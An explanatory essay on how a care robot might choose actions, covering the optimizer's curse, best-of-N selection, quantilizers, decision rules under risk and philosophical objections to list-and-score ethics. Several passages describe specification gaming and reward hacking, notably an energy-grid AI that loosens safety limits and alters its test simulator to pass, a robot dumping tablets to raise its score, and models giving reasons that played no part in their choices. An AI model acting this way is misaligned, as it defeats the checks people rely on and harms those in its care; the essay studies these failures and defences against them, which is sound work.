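The change could also happen by mistake. If a programmer recorded harms as positive numbers and forgot to reverse the sign, the care robot's scores would become 0 for doing nothing, −0.2 for reminding now, −0.8 for reminding in an hour, 0.2 for calling the nurse and 0.8 for messaging the daughter. The robot would then message the daughter, which was originally the worst option.

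## Picking one: why the highest score can be the wrong choice

In the last step, the robot takes the option with the highest score. Every score is an estimate, so an option can come first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. The robot therefore tends to choose options it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and expects to get its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on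 average.

| Number of options, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler's own figures stop at 10 options. The last two rows apply the same calculation to longer lists.

The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that works for any unbiased estimates:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because the winner has the highest estimate of all.
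2. On average, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value.
3. That true value is at least as high as the winner's true value.

On average, then, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

This is a problem for a robot that generates many options. Suppose the care robot's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and asking the patient why she refuses is truly worth 1.4. If the list also contains five worthless options, their highest estimate averages 0.58, and asking usually wins. With 1,000 worthless options, their highest estimate averages 1.62, so the robot will choose a worthless option more often than not.

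The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −1, 0 and 1, again with errors of 1. The average disappointment was 0.54, and the best option won 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the average disappointment was 0.21 and the best option won 92% of the time. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original 0.22 and 0.05 after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation.

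Shared errors also do less damage. If the robot overestimates how cooperative the patient is tonight, it may overrate both reminders by the same amount, leaving their ranking unchanged.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence of an option's value and combine it with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ. The corrected score is then:

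corrected score = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The larger the error, the closer w is to 0 and the closer the corrected score is to the mean.

If m and w are the same for every option, the correction changes the scores but not their order. Without it, the robot would have chosen the same option but overestimated its value. The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal explains that an uncertain option can rank above a better one because its estimate can be too high by a larger amount.

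Suppose the care robot considers phoning an old friend of the patient, which it has never tried. With m = 0 and τ = 1, the correction reverses the order:

| Option | Estimate | Typical error (σ) | w | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind in an hour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Phone an old friend | 1.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

If the prior and the error sizes are right, choosing by corrected scores removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where a decision maker would get these probabilities.

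Sometimes the builder can estimate the prior from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior and the individual values together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, mentions a similar analysis that its author and co-authors published a year later. Suppose 100 estimates have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.25, and errors account for 1 of this. The true values then have a variance of about 0.25, so w is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The builder still has to know how large the errors are, and a new kind of action may not resemble the other 100.

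Ben-Haim also offers a method that needs no prior, but the builder has to set and justify a minimum acceptable value. Each option's margin is how far its estimate can fall before reaching that minimum, divided by the estimate's typical error. The robot picks the option with the largest margin. If the minimum is 0.2, the reminder has a margin of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.2 and the phone call has a margin of (1.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, so the robot gives the reminder. If the minimum is 1, the reminder's estimate is already below it, so the robot makes the phone call.

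### When searching harder gives worse results

The errors discussed so far were random. A score can also be systematically wrong, and a wider search is then more likely to find the actions where it is most wrong. Suppose a builder scores the robot by how many tablets have left the dispenser. As long as the robot only gives reminders and fetches water, this is a fair measure of how many the patient swallows. But the robot would get the highest score by tipping all the tablets into the bin.

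Researchers can measure this effect in language models with a method called best-of-N. A program generates N answers to a question, scores each with a reward model (a program trained to predict answer quality), and returns the highest-scoring one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with a small language model on questions with known answers, so they could check whether higher-scoring answers were really better.

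| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with a penalty for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

To calculate the penalty, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The second network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score.

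The penalty helped on all three tests, but on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard the program did even better when it ignored the reward model and picked the answer with the smallest penalty. Its accuracy at N = 512 was then 11.9% and 22.1%, respectively, so using the reward model's scores on those tests made its choices among 512 answers worse. A better reward model might have stayed useful as the number of answers grew.

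Picking the highest score can often go wrong even when the scores are unreliable for only a few answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built scores that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. If this flaw affects the top 5% of answers, the program returns an answer from that range whenever at least one of the n answers it compares falls there. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five answers and 92% for 50.

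Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, for instance, it can't rise again. This makes the best n fairly easy to find if the builder can measure true quality for a sample of answers. They also tested a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes picks a lower one. With the 5% flaw and about 50 answers, a well-tuned version of this rule gave 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score. For a care robot, tuning would require tracking what happened to real patients.

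*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that choosing the highest-scoring action leads to disaster if the system is capable enough. Its example is an AI that runs the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

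Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a safe score must contain. The designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. In their example, this could mean specifying millions or billions.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is unrealistic because someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that others are too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that there would still be far too many groups. But they leave other kinds of generalization for future work, and their argument for expecting catastrophe depends on how far a real system can generalize.

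They also prove that a flawed score can be useful if the system pursues it only to a limited degree, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable score and limit exist, but not how to find them.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

One way to limit a search is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behavior. For a care robot, this could be how often nurses take each action after a refusal.
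2. Rank the actions by expected value.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, such as the top 10%.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

When q is 10%, the actions that remain become at most ten times as likely as before, so if the score misses some harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Suppose nurses take a disastrous action once in 1,000 refusals, the action does 1,000 points of harm, and the flawed score ranks it first.

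| Method | Chance of the disastrous action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nurses | 0.001 | 1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 10% | 0.01 | 10 |
| Take the highest score | 1 | 1,000 |

Best-of-N has a similar limit. A program can only return an answer it has generated, so generating N answers makes any given answer at most N times as likely to be returned. With N = 512, the expected harm can be up to 512 times that of generating a single answer, so the limit doesn't provide much protection.

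*New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the base distribution. If the nurses' habits are bad, a limit of ten times their expected harm still allows something worse.

According to the same summary, quantilizers also do badly in repeated choices. The factor of ten applies to each choice, so a harmful combination of actions on two evenings can become 100 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices. A program can calculate the result in polynomial time, but the extended method assumes that the harm from each choice is independent of the other choices. This assumption is false for a medicine that builds up in the body, because a dose that is harmless on one evening can be dangerous after nine others.

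Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the score can miss. Suppose nurses sometimes chat with patients, which occasionally prevents a suicide, but the score doesn't count this benefit. The benefit might outweigh some hidden harm elsewhere in the nurses' behavior. A quantilizer could drop the chatting and keep the harm. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

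Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to drive out of a valley to a finish line, but its score measured only how far right it was, so the program trained to maximize the score parked the car on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% also did much better than simply copying people in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but quantilizers did slightly worse than copying in the other two tasks.

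These results support using a quantilizer instead of a maximizer when the score is poor, but they don't show that using the score improves on ordinary human behavior. *When to use quantilization* leaves future experiments to test whether the method's assumptions fit any important real task.

### Risk and the three drugs

Even with perfect scores, a builder has to decide how much risk the machine should take. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the right choice is certain not to have the best outcome. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will partly cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. Suppose a partial cure is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000.

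| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The doctor should clearly prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do more good. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, prescribing A is wrong. Many consequentialists avoid this result by judging actions on their expected value instead.

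A machine that scores only the most likely outcome of each action would get this case wrong. If B has a 60% chance of being the cure, its most likely outcome is worth 100, so the machine would prescribe it. But if p is the probability that B is the cure, B's expected value is 100p − 1,000(1 − p), which is higher than 80 only if p is above about 98%. The consequence engine in the e-puck robots had the same weakness because it simulated only one outcome for each move.

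The list of three drugs may also be incomplete. A test that identified the cure would let the doctor score 100 instead of 80, so testing first is the best option if the delay and discomfort lower the score by less than 20 points.

A more cautious rule, called maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. It also chooses drug A, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose drug D has a 0.9 chance of curing this complaint and a more serious one, worth 210, and a 0.1 chance of killing the patient:

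0.9 × 210 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = 89

D's expected value is 9 points higher than A's, but maximin still selects A. A defender of expected value can say that anyone who objects to D must rate death below −1,000. If death is rated at −1,100, D's score falls to 79, which is lower than A's. The objector may mean this. But someone could accept all the original numbers and still object, because this patient takes the risk only once, and cures for other patients won't compensate her if she dies.

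Maximin's weakness is that it ignores probabilities. A reminder has a tiny chance of startling the patient into a fatal fall, and a missed dose has a tiny chance of killing her. Her death is therefore the worst case whether or not the robot reminds her, so the rule can't choose between the two.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a system that never acts is safe but useless, while one that maximizes expected utility may accept a substantial chance of a bad result. *Quantile Maximization* sets out a family of rules that judge each option by a chosen point in its range of outcomes, ordered from worst to best. Maximin belongs to this family and uses the worst outcome. If the chosen point is 5% of the way up the range, drug D counts as −1,000 and A wins, but at 20%, D counts as 210 and wins. D would still count as 210 if its bad outcome were a million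 times worse, because the rule ignores everything below the chosen point.

### When several agents are choosing

So far, the robot has predicted what other people will do and chosen its action accordingly. This can lead to a poor result when the others are making the same kind of choice. In an example the philosopher Donald Regan published in 1980, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button and must decide whether to push it. The numbers measure how good each result is overall.

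| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has done the best thing available, since pushing alone would have lowered the total from 6 to 0. So both have done what act consequentialism requires, but together they get 6 when they could have had 10. They would also satisfy the theory if they both pushed, so they can't use it to decide which of the two patterns to aim for.

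Two care robots could face this problem if it takes both to lift a patient safely out of a chair. If p is the chance that the other robot lifts, lifting scores 10p and waiting scores 6(1 − p), so a robot should lift when p is above 0.375. If both robots start with an estimate of 0.3, neither will lift. Each will then record that the other didn't lift and lower its estimate, so the patient will stay in the chair even as the robots' predictions become more accurate.

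Regan's solution is for each agent to cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. The agent first finds out who is willing, then works out the best joint plan for that group and does its part. Whiff and Poof both push if both are willing. If Poof is unwilling and isn't going to push, Whiff doesn't push either, and they get 6. Under the simpler rule "do your part in the best overall plan", Whiff would push alone and they would get 0.

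The principle requires agents to recognise who is willing, which is easier for two robots of the same make than for a robot and a tired nurse. The robots could exchange messages before lifting. If messages can get lost, the robots can never both be completely certain that the other will lift, however many messages they send, because the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. But lifting is worthwhile once each is more than 37.5% sure that the other will lift.

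### When there is no single best option

Sometimes no option has the highest score. Suppose a robot manages a gift for future patients that grows by 5% a year, and it can spend the money in any year. Waiting another year always pays for more care, so each year scores higher than the one before, but never spending the money pays for none. Theorists often exclude such cases by assumption. Marklund and colleagues, for example, assume that a best course of action exists.

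A real computer can store only a limited number of dates, so its list does have a last entry. In many programming languages that last date is 31 December 9999, and the robot would choose it. A sensible person would pick an earlier date, knowing that a slightly later one would have scored higher.

Several options can also tie for first place. If their scores are exactly equal, the robot can choose at random or let the patient choose. But two options can seem tied when they are actually hard to compare. One way to tell is to improve one of them slightly. If calling the nurse and messaging the daughter were equally good, the robot should prefer calling the nurse once the nurse also offers to bring a cup of tea. If the tea doesn't make calling the nurse the better option, the two weren't equal and shouldn't have been given the same score.

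Ordinary morality also allows people to do less than the best. A nurse may go home at the end of her shift even if staying would do more good, though we would praise her for staying. Act consequentialism implies that leaving is wrong.

The usual reason for this freedom is that the nurse would have to give something up to stay. A robot gives up nothing by working all night, but there is another reason to let it choose a lower-scoring action. If it could only take the highest score, it would have to overrule a patient who prefers a reminder time that scores slightly lower. Baum and Slavkovik's separate assessment stage avoids this because it can permit both times and leave the choice to the patient.

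### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a different way to choose, which he called satisficing. The agent sets a level that counts as good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. The agent lowers the level if good options are hard to find and raises it if they are easy to find. A robot that generates options until one scores at least 1 is satisficing with a fixed level.

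Simon's method saves effort, and it works even when there is no best option. Some philosophers have made it a moral standard, under which any action with good enough results is right. The main objection is that this standard permits choosing a worse option for no reason. Suppose the robot has two ways to ask the patient why she refuses, and both take the same effort. Asking quietly at her bedside scores 1.4, and asking over a loudspeaker in the hall scores 1. If 1 is good enough, the standard allows the robot to use the loudspeaker and embarrass her for no benefit.

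This objection is convincing against satisficing as a moral standard, but it doesn't refute satisficing as a way of searching. A robot that stops at the loudspeaker because it hasn't yet considered the bedside saves some effort. Once it has scored both, saving effort no longer justifies choosing the loudspeaker. A builder can fix this by making the robot take the best option it has examined so far, unless there is a reason not to. A very high score may be a sign of an error, for example, which is why a quantilizer sometimes passes over the top-scoring action.

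MIRI also warns that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a machine that maximizes the score is an effective way to reach any given level. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if its base distribution comes from what nurses do, because nurses very rarely build machines when a patient refuses a tablet.

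## Whether ethical choice is a selection from a list at all

Several moral philosophers deny that choosing well consists of listing the options, predicting their effects and scoring them. They think good people rarely choose this way, and that someone who always did would be worse for it. A builder can admit that these steps are hard without accepting this objection.

Stenseke's ten-line search helps identify what each of them rejects. Line 3 goes through the list, line 4 looks up a score, line 5 compares it with the best so far, and line 10 returns the action with the best score.

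### Murdoch: attention comes before the list

In her 1962 essay "The Idea of Perfection", the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch compared the usual picture of moral choice to a visit to a shop, where the customer assesses the goods objectively and picks one. Samuel's *Thin as a Needle, Quick as a Flash* quotes her objection that "at crucial moments of choice most of the business of choosing is already over".

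Attention comes first, a word Murdoch took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. It means looking at a particular person patiently, justly and lovingly. In Murdoch's main example, a mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, undignified and juvenile, but always treats her politely. Then she admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the younger woman as simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has moved away or died, so the change never shows in anything the mother does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, the case is meant to show that moral activity can take place entirely in someone's mind.

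Cooper and Lawson-Frost (2021), in *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision*, give a more everyday case. Stopping never occurs to most people who walk past a homeless person, so they don't decide against it.

Murdoch therefore objects to the inputs of the search. The algorithm takes the list of options and their scores as given, but she thinks a person's goodness lies largely in how they arrive at the list and the scores. Suppose a nurse sees the patient who refuses her tablet as difficult, and thinks only of insisting or giving up. If the nurse looks again and sees that the patient is afraid of choking, asking about the fear or fetching water comes to mind, and insisting now seems cruel. The list and the scores change together because both depended on how the nurse saw the patient. A robot that generates more options might still score them all as if the patient were simply difficult.

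Attention isn't enough by itself, though. If two patients fall at once, a nurse who sees both clearly still has to decide whom to help first. Looking again can also make things worse. Cooper and Lawson-Frost mention Othello, who believes he has finally seen the truth about his wife when someone has tricked him. Murdoch simply assumes that the mother's new view is accurate.

### McDowell: some reasons fall silent

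In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person on her way to a party notices that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. That fact stands out to her, so she misses the party and talks to the friend.

On the usual view, the fun of the party is a reason to go, and the friend's trouble outweighs it. McDowell thinks that a requirement of virtue can instead silence the reasons against it. To him, the fun of the party is no reason to leave a friend in trouble, though it would be a good reason to go on another evening. He therefore rejects line 5, because the fun doesn't count against comforting the friend and so there are no scores to compare.

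McDowell starts from a distinction of Aristotle's. Two people stay with their friend, one gladly and the other while fighting an urge to leave for the party. Aristotle counted only the first as virtuous and called the second continent, or roughly self-controlled. McDowell argues that this distinction makes no sense if virtuous people weigh reasons against each other. If a virtuous person gives the party some weight as a reason, there seems to be nothing wrong with feeling an equally strong pull towards it.

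Silencing can also change what someone does. Suppose comforting the friend is worth 20 points, and the food and music at the party are worth 5 each. Someone who weighs these values stays with the friend, because 20 is more than 10. If an old schoolmate worth 5 and a useful business contact worth 6 will also be there, the party is worth 21 and she goes. If her friend's trouble silences such attractions, she stays no matter how many are added. Someone having a heart attack at the party would still matter, because it would change what the situation requires.

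Philosophers still disagree about whether good people are like this. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, considers a host who would like another slice of chocolate cake when taking it would leave her guests short. On the weighing view, the taste of the cake is a reason to take it, though she may override that reason without effort. On the silencing view, it isn't a reason at all. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, objects that virtue can require sacrifice, and that a wise person recognises this. Liberti (2022), in *Virtue and Continence*, describes a related worry that a person who silences something valuable may feel no genuine loss in giving it up. But *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that if virtue can require sacrifice, there is no principled reason why a virtuous person couldn't feel torn. The absence of inner conflict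 would then no longer separate virtue from self-control.

Baxley's objection matters in practice for a robot. Suppose it has promised to read to one patient at eight, but another patient falls and needs help. If the fall silences the promise and the robot keeps no record of it, the robot has no reason to apologise afterwards. A robot that records the broken promise as a loss can apologise and read to the first patient at nine.

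McDowell also doubts that anyone could write the value function. He thinks any set of moral rules, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Nobody can rank a good person's concerns in advance for every situation either, so a programmer couldn't write "friends before parties" and expect it always to be right.

### Dancy: no feature always counts the same way

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy developed a similar doubt into a view called particularism. He holds that a feature favouring an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. In Dancy's example, the borrower no longer has that reason after discovering that the lender stole the book from a library.

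This is an objection to line 4 if the score comes from a formula that gives each feature a fixed number of points. Suppose the care robot's formula always subtracts points for asking again after a refusal. One patient has told the robot, "If I refuse in the evening, ask me again, because I get muddled." Her refusal tonight is a reason to ask again, so the formula subtracts points when it should add them.

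The builder can add an exception, but may need many more, because any feature might change how much the others matter. Stenseke's oracle would avoid the problem because it returns one score for the whole action in its situation. Programs that learn from examples can partly avoid it too, since they don't need a fixed weight for each feature. But an auditor can then no longer read the weights off a table.

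Particularism is a claim about what exceptions could arise, but a builder also needs to know how often they do. In a care home, pain nearly always counts against an action, so a simple formula with a few well-chosen exceptions might rarely go wrong there, even if Dancy is right that no list of exceptions would ever be complete.

### Williams: one thought too many

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that the man has "one thought too many" if he thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. His wife might have hoped that the first thought was enough. A man who compares the expected value of saving each person is even further from what she hoped for.

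A more ordinary case comes from the American philosopher Michael Stocker. A patient in hospital thanks a friend for visiting and gradually realises that the friend came only because he thought it was his duty. Most people would be hurt to learn this, and it would hardly help to hear that the friend had ranked visiting slightly above his other options.

Williams's objection applies from line 3, where the search starts going through the alternatives. The fault is in running the search, even though line 10 returns the wife. Williams distrusted moral theory more generally. He thought no ethical theory could supply "a decision procedure for moral reasoning", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes from a 1981 remark of his.

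*The Alienation Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, describes a reply called subsumption. On this view, a utilitarian's concern for the general good can include a direct concern for each person. The man wants to save his wife for her own sake, and would want to save the stranger for the stranger's sake. This answers the charge that he cares only about a total. But he still compares her with the stranger, and she may object to that too.

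The objection is weaker against a care robot than against a husband. A patient who would be hurt to learn that her friend had scored the visit against other options would probably expect a robot to do so. The scoring would matter more if a company sold her the robot as a companion that loves her, though the fault would then lie with the company's claim.

### Saving the theory without the design

Consequentialists can answer these objections much as they answer the demand for an exact search. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguishes an account of what makes acts right, now called a criterion of rightness, from a procedure for deciding what to do, now called a decision procedure. Similarly, a metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, but a jeweller tests a ring with a drop of acid. Bales argues that practical difficulties in applying act utilitarianism don't refute it, because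 they are difficulties with a decision procedure.

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) uses this idea to answer the worry about love and friendship. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that does the most good, but doesn't insist on thinking like a consequentialist. In one example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart. Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although giving the fare to charity would do more good. Under act consequentialism the trip is wrong. Yet Juan's character may still be the best one for him to have, because he might do less good over his life if he were someone who could always forgo such a visit.

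The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose earlier account of morality Murdoch had criticized, divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple, well-learned principles, such as not lying. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classifies both Hare's and Railton's views as indirect utilitarianism.

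A consequentialist can recommend not calculating. Suppose that lying to the patient would do 5 points of good on 2 of 100 evenings and 5 points of harm on the other 98. One robot works out each evening whether to lie and is right 90% of the time, while another never lies. The robot that never lies does better, because the other's mistaken lies do more harm than its correct lies do good.

| Robot | Good from helpful lies | Harm from harmful lies | Total |
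|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates each evening | 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9 | 98 × 0.1 × 5 = 49 | −40 |
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under act consequentialism, the honest robot acts wrongly on two evenings, but it is still the better robot to build, by 40 points. Calculating would be better only if the first robot were right more than 98% of the time.

Bales's distinction therefore protects act consequentialism but not the list-and-pick design, which is a decision procedure. A builder who accepts the distinction can no longer argue that a robot should list and score its options because the right action is the one with the best consequences. The builder has to show that this procedure leads to better results than others, and in the example it doesn't.

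Hare allowed one exception, an imagined "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would need only the critical level. A robot that can't search every plan, and may overlook tomorrow's blood test, isn't an archangel. It has different weaknesses from a person's, such as missing context rather than favouring itself, so it may need different rules.

Calculation also tends to return at a higher level. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton hasn't solved the problem for friendship. A sophisticated consequentialist may not think about the general good while visiting a friend, but a commitment to it still governs the friendship, and they think this governing condition is the problem, whatever the visitor's motives. A robot with good habits would be subject to a similar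 condition if another program checked whether the habits still did good. That program would have to compare alternatives, though perhaps once a month instead of every evening.

### Putting perception and silencing into the algorithm

A builder can try to answer these objections while keeping the design. The description of the situation, s, can include whatever a good person would notice, so that those details affect the list, A(s). The value function can take the whole situation as input, so that a feature counts differently in different situations. To handle silencing, the robot can filter options as it does for duties, deleting every option that fails to do what the situation requires before it scores the rest.

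When a patient falls, the filter removes vacuuming from the robot's options, no matter how many rooms need it. If there are two equally good ways to help her up, the robot can still choose the one that doesn't muddy the carpet.

This translation may reproduce a good person's behaviour exactly, but it makes the search almost redundant. If the filter leaves only one option, line 5 has nothing to compare it with. The important moral step was recognising what the situation required, and the algorithm has no instructions for that. Almost any behaviour can be described as taking the top entry on some list, much as a builder can rewrite almost any moral theory as a ranking of outcomes, but even a true description may not help anyone build the machine.

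The builder could train a program to recognise requirements from examples, which is roughly how McDowell thinks people learn them. A child sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then copes with new ones. But McDowell borrows a warning from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is carrying on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fitted both the teacher's rule and his own.

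People seldom diverge like this. McDowell, quoting the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, attributes this to shared interests, feelings and reactions, including a shared sense of what is funny or outrageous. A robot trained on nurses' decisions gets the examples without most of that background. It could agree with the nurses for 1,000 evenings and then do something they would find outrageous. But language models learn from an enormous written record of people's reactions, which may keep them closer to us than Wittgenstein's pupil. Only tests on unfamiliar cases can show how close, and no number of tests can rule out a later divergence.

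Murdoch's mother-in-law is harder to represent as choosing from a list because she has no decision to make. The builder could add "look at the patient again" to the list and score it by how much a better view would improve later choices. But the robot would have to estimate the chance that it had misjudged the patient, and it would base that estimate on its current view of her. If it rated her as almost certainly just stubborn, looking again would score close to zero. The mother-in-law looked again because she distrusted her own judgement. A builder could imitate this by making the robot describe the patient afresh after every second refusal without scoring that step first, which would help because the robot couldn't choose to skip it.

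### Choosing well and acting well

Many builders would say that only the robot's behaviour matters, because a patient who gets the right tablet, gently and on time, is no worse off if the robot feels nothing. Stenseke calls debates about whether machines could have free will, human-like rationality or consciousness "practically otiose", meaning that they don't help anyone build an ethical machine. He also treats virtue as a learning problem and finds that learning can be intractable too, so turning to virtue doesn't easily solve the computing problem.

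Even someone who cares only about a robot's behaviour has grounds for wanting it to respond to reasons. McDowell gives the example of a lioness defending her cubs. He says we call her courageous only by courtesy, because she acts from instinct and not for a reason. Her instinct keeps the cubs just as safe, which seems to support the builders, but it would also make her attack a vet who had come to treat them. An agent that responds to something that usually accompanies a good reason, and not to the reason itself, will go wrong when one occurs without the other. For example, a robot that has learned to back off whenever a patient says no will also back off when she says "No, don't leave me."

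Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, takes a position between the two. He counts a machine as an agent if we can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons it gives, as well as by its program. His example is a household robot that explains it hasn't washed the dishes because its joints are rusting and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that if the robot can routinely give answers like this, we can rationally treat it as an agent, although it has no emotions.

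A list-and-pick robot could meet this standard. It might tell the patient that it waited an hour because an immediate reminder would probably have annoyed her. But a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A builder can test for this by changing the supposed reason. If the robot learns that this patient likes prompt reminders and still waits an hour, it wasn't waiting to avoid annoying her.

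Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the company hopes Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. This division is reasonable if judgement handles unforeseen cases better and a few mistakes would be too serious to risk. Only the models' behaviour can show how far training has achieved what the company wants.

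If Murdoch is right, a machine that always acted well might still lack something by not choosing as a good person does, since the mother-in-law in her example improved without acting any differently. That is a good reason not to call the care robot virtuous based on its record alone, but a weak reason to keep it out of a patient's home. A person can hide a harsh opinion behind good manners for years, but the robot's program determines all its behavior, so if it labels the patient "difficult", that label can affect every list of actions it makes for her.

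## Designs that do without the full list, and when the full list is good enough

If the care robot can't list everything it might do, its builder can have it rule actions out before scoring any, keep a few prepared plans, or put more effort into some decisions than others. The builder can also have a language model suggest a handful of actions and then check them. Each approach gives up something that a full search would provide, and for some machines the full list is still the better choice.

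### Rules before scores

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The drone's ordinary controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, and the governor sat between the controller and the weapons. It worked as follows:

1. Turn sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
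2. Compare the proposed attack with every prohibition in the laws of war and the mission's own rules. Block the attack if it breaks one.
3. Check whether any of the mission's rules requires an attack. Block it if none does.
4. Starting with the most effective weapon, try each position from which it could destroy the target. Discard positions that break a prohibition and keep the one that would do the least damage.
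5. If that is still too much damage for the target's military importance, try a weaker weapon. Block the attack if no weapon will do.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position that spared both buildings, though the attack might still have killed the people in the taxi.

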